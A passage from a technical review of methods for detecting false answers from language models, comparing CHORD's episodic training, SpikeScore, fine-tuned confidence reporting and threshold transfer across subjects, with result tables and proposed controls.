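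A bigger concern is that the episodes simulate a smaller shift than the one in the test. If the target family is Llama, the source models are three Qwens and two Ministrals. Whichever model the program holds out, at least one other model from its family stays in the virtual training set, so no episode simulates an entirely new family. Holding out a whole family would match the test better, but would leave only one family for virtual training.

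### How much did the episodes add?

The table gives AUROC averaged over the eight target models. The third column shows the same detector with pooled training. InterrogateLLM, the best competitor on average, needs no training. It prompts the language model to reconstruct the question from the answer and checks how well the reconstruction matches the original.

| Questions | CHORD | CHORD, pooled training | InterrogateLLM |
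|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reading | 0.802 | 0.721 | 0.710 |
| School mathematics | 0.830 | 0.757 | 0.730 |
| Python programs | 0.734 | 0.671 | 0.694 |
| Tool calls | 0.856 | 0.774 | 0.742 |
| All seven benchmarks | 0.804 | 0.727 | 0.715 |

Episodic training raised the average by 7.7 points and the result on every target model by at least 6.7 points. The table has no error bars, but a gain this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance. With pooled training, CHORD was only 1.2 points better than a method that needs no training, and it was worse on Python programs.

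The attention to relations mattered just as much. The average was 0.708 with episodes but without this attention. As with the depth estimator, neither part helped much without the other. Deng and colleagues didn't include a version without either, so the size of this interaction is unknown.

The pooled version also removes the held-out model, the trial steps and the auxiliary loss together. An auxiliary loss might help as ordinary regularisation even if it were learned from random batches instead of a held-out model, so training h that way would be a useful control. A second control, training CHORD with MLDG's update rule, would show whether learning a loss is better than adding the virtual testing loss directly. How carefully the pooled version was tuned also matters, since MLDG's early advantage disappeared under equal tuning.

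CHORD's much larger lead over other trained detectors is less informative. Four of them averaged between 0.498 and 0.518, but they were designed for a single model. Padding hidden states from different models to the same length doesn't make their entries comparable.

Deng and colleagues also kept the language model fixed while training on six benchmarks and testing on the seventh. CHORD scored 0.780, and the ordinary trained detectors scored between 0.637 and 0.680, higher than they had on new models. This fits the explanation that mismatched hidden states caused their failure on new models. No test combined an unseen model with an unseen benchmark.

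### Looking for a signal that already transfers

Much of the same group had already tried to solve the problem of new subjects without episodes. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, had noticed that a language model tends to contradict itself more in a long conversation if its first answer was false. Their method asks the model a series of follow-up questions until it has given 20 answers. SAPLMA, a small network trained on hidden states from a single dataset, scores how likely each answer is to be false. The SpikeScore is the sharpest bend in this sequence:

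max |s_(k+1) − 2s_k + s_(k−1)|

where s_k is the score of the k-th answer. If the scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3, the sharpest bend is at 0.9 and the SpikeScore is 1.2. If a new subject raises every score by 0.1, the SpikeScore is still 1.2. This probably helps to explain why it transfers better than the scores it is built from, because a detector that is uniformly too suspicious of a new subject can still produce the right bends.

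Deng and colleagues trained on each of six datasets in turn and tested on the other five. The table gives the average AUROC. ICR Probe is another detector they class as specialised for new subjects.

| Language model | SAPLMA alone | InterrogateLLM | ICR Probe | SpikeScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.569 | 0.650 | 0.746 | 0.747 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.576 | 0.702 | 0.744 | 0.786 |
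| Qwen, 8 billion | 0.571 | 0.670 | 0.738 | 0.747 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 0.579 | 0.683 | 0.744 | 0.787 |

The same SAPLMA network went from barely useful to the best average on all four models, although its lead over ICR Probe was negligible on the smallest one. It needs 19 extra answers for every answer it checks.

The paper also proves that a false answer gets a higher SpikeScore than a true one with a probability of at least 0.775, provided that the averages and spreads of the scores stay within certain limits. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model met these limits on a mixture of the test datasets. But after training on CommonsenseQA, one of the six datasets, its AUROC averaged only 0.745. This doesn't strictly contradict the bound, because the bound applies to the mixture and 0.745 is an average over separate datasets. The bound therefore guarantees little about any particular subject.

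CHORD's main comparison doesn't include SpikeScore, which would have been an interesting rival. SpikeScore can also use scores that need no training, such as perplexity, which measures how improbable a model's words are under its own probabilities. This version could therefore run on any new model whose word probabilities are available. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SpikeScore raised perplexity's AUROC from 0.643 to 0.716.

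### Teaching a model to report its confidence

A language model can also state its confidence as a number next to its answer, so the task model is its own confidence estimator. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to state their confidence better.

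They sampled several answers to each training question and measured how often the most common answer appeared. They then set the target confidence for each level of agreement to the model's observed accuracy at that level. For example, if the model was right on 60% of the questions where eight out of ten answers agreed, the target confidence for those questions was about 0.6. The training questions covered academic subjects, school mathematics and trivia. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's results on the training subjects and on three new ones. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

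| Test questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| School mathematics | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Trivia | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Common misconceptions (new) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Medicine (new) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Law (new) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

AUROC rose by 4 to 6 points on the new subjects, compared with 11 to 24 on the familiar ones. Accuracy hardly changed, so the gains don't come from the model making mistakes that are easier to detect. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore transfers to some extent, but most of its benefit is limited to the subjects it covered.

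Calibration got worse on common misconceptions. Before fine-tuning, the model usually stated a confidence of 0.85 to 0.95 on the training subjects. The large calibration gaps on those subjects imply that it was often wrong, so fine-tuning must have lowered its confidence a lot. If its confidence on misconceptions was similarly high, the gap of 0.10 suggests that it was usually right about them, and the same reduction could easily have made it underconfident. The model may also have given the same false answer consistently, which this training would treat as knowledge.

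Transfer to another kind of confidence task was weaker still. Steyvers and colleagues also trained the models to pick which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on these comparisons didn't improve the numerical reports, nor did the reverse reliably help. Training on both tasks raised GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC on the new subjects by a further 3 points. The combined training also improved the Llama model's numerical reports, but its comparisons were worse than after training on comparisons alone. More varied training therefore seems able to help without episodes, although not always.

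### When false answers become more or less common

Even a detector that ranks answers well needs a threshold for flagging them. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested whether a threshold chosen on one subject works on others, using six detection methods and four small language models. Each model answered 50 questions per subject. On common misconceptions, 93% of the answers were false, compared with 74% on general search questions and 2.5% on school science. For each subject, Cherif chose the threshold with the best F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are false) and recall (the share of false answers that are flagged). The table shows the F1 of these thresholds on every subject, averaged over the six methods.

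| Threshold chosen on | School science | Search questions | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Search questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Misconceptions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Cherif concludes that these results depend mainly on the share of false answers. The study is small, with only five false answers in school science, but simple arithmetic supports the conclusion. A detector that flags 80% of false answers and 30% of correct ones has an F1 of 0.88 when 93% of answers are false, but only 0.12 when 2.5% are. Its AUROC could be the same in both cases, because it distinguishes false answers from correct ones equally well.

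The high scores in the table are also less impressive than they look. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.85 on search questions and 0.96 on misconceptions, higher than any threshold in the table. On school science it would give 0.05, almost exactly the same as the two transferred thresholds, which probably flagged nearly every answer.

Qu and colleagues vary the share of correct predictions during training, but this doesn't establish the share in a new setting, and the meaning of a score depends on that share. Suppose an estimator trained on batches in which half the answers are false gives an answer a 90% chance of being false, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 2.5% of answers in the new setting are false, the odds that an answer is false before it is scored are 1 to 39 instead of 1 to 1. The corrected odds are then 9 to 39, or a probability of 19%. If 93% are false, the corrected probability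 is more than 99%. The correction assumes that only the share has changed, and it requires an estimate of the new share.

CHORD balances true and false answers in its batches where possible, so its episodes don't deliberately vary the proportion of each. Its main results use only AUROC, which doesn't measure whether a threshold chosen on the source models would work on a new model.

### The missing test against fine-tuning

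Labelling 100 random answers from a new model would be enough to estimate its share of false answers to within about ten percentage points, and the same labels could be used to fine-tune the detector. But none of the four papers' main experiments compares episodic training with fine-tuning the same detector on labelled answers from the new model or subject. CHORD's control is pooled training without target answers, and Steyvers and colleagues fine-tune without episodes.

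A direct test could compare two versions of CHORD, one trained with episodes and one with pooled training. Researchers would fine-tune both on 0, 50, 200 and 1,000 labelled answers from the target model, then test them on new questions. The episodes would save very little labelling if the pooled version caught up after 50 answers, but would be worth their extra computation if it still lagged after 1,000.

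Fine-tuning takes unusually little effort in CHORD's setting because the benchmark questions already have reference answers. A new language model can answer the training questions, and GPT-4o can label those answers as it did for the source models. The case for episodes is stronger when there are no reference answers, as with questions from a company's own customers, because each label might then require an expert.
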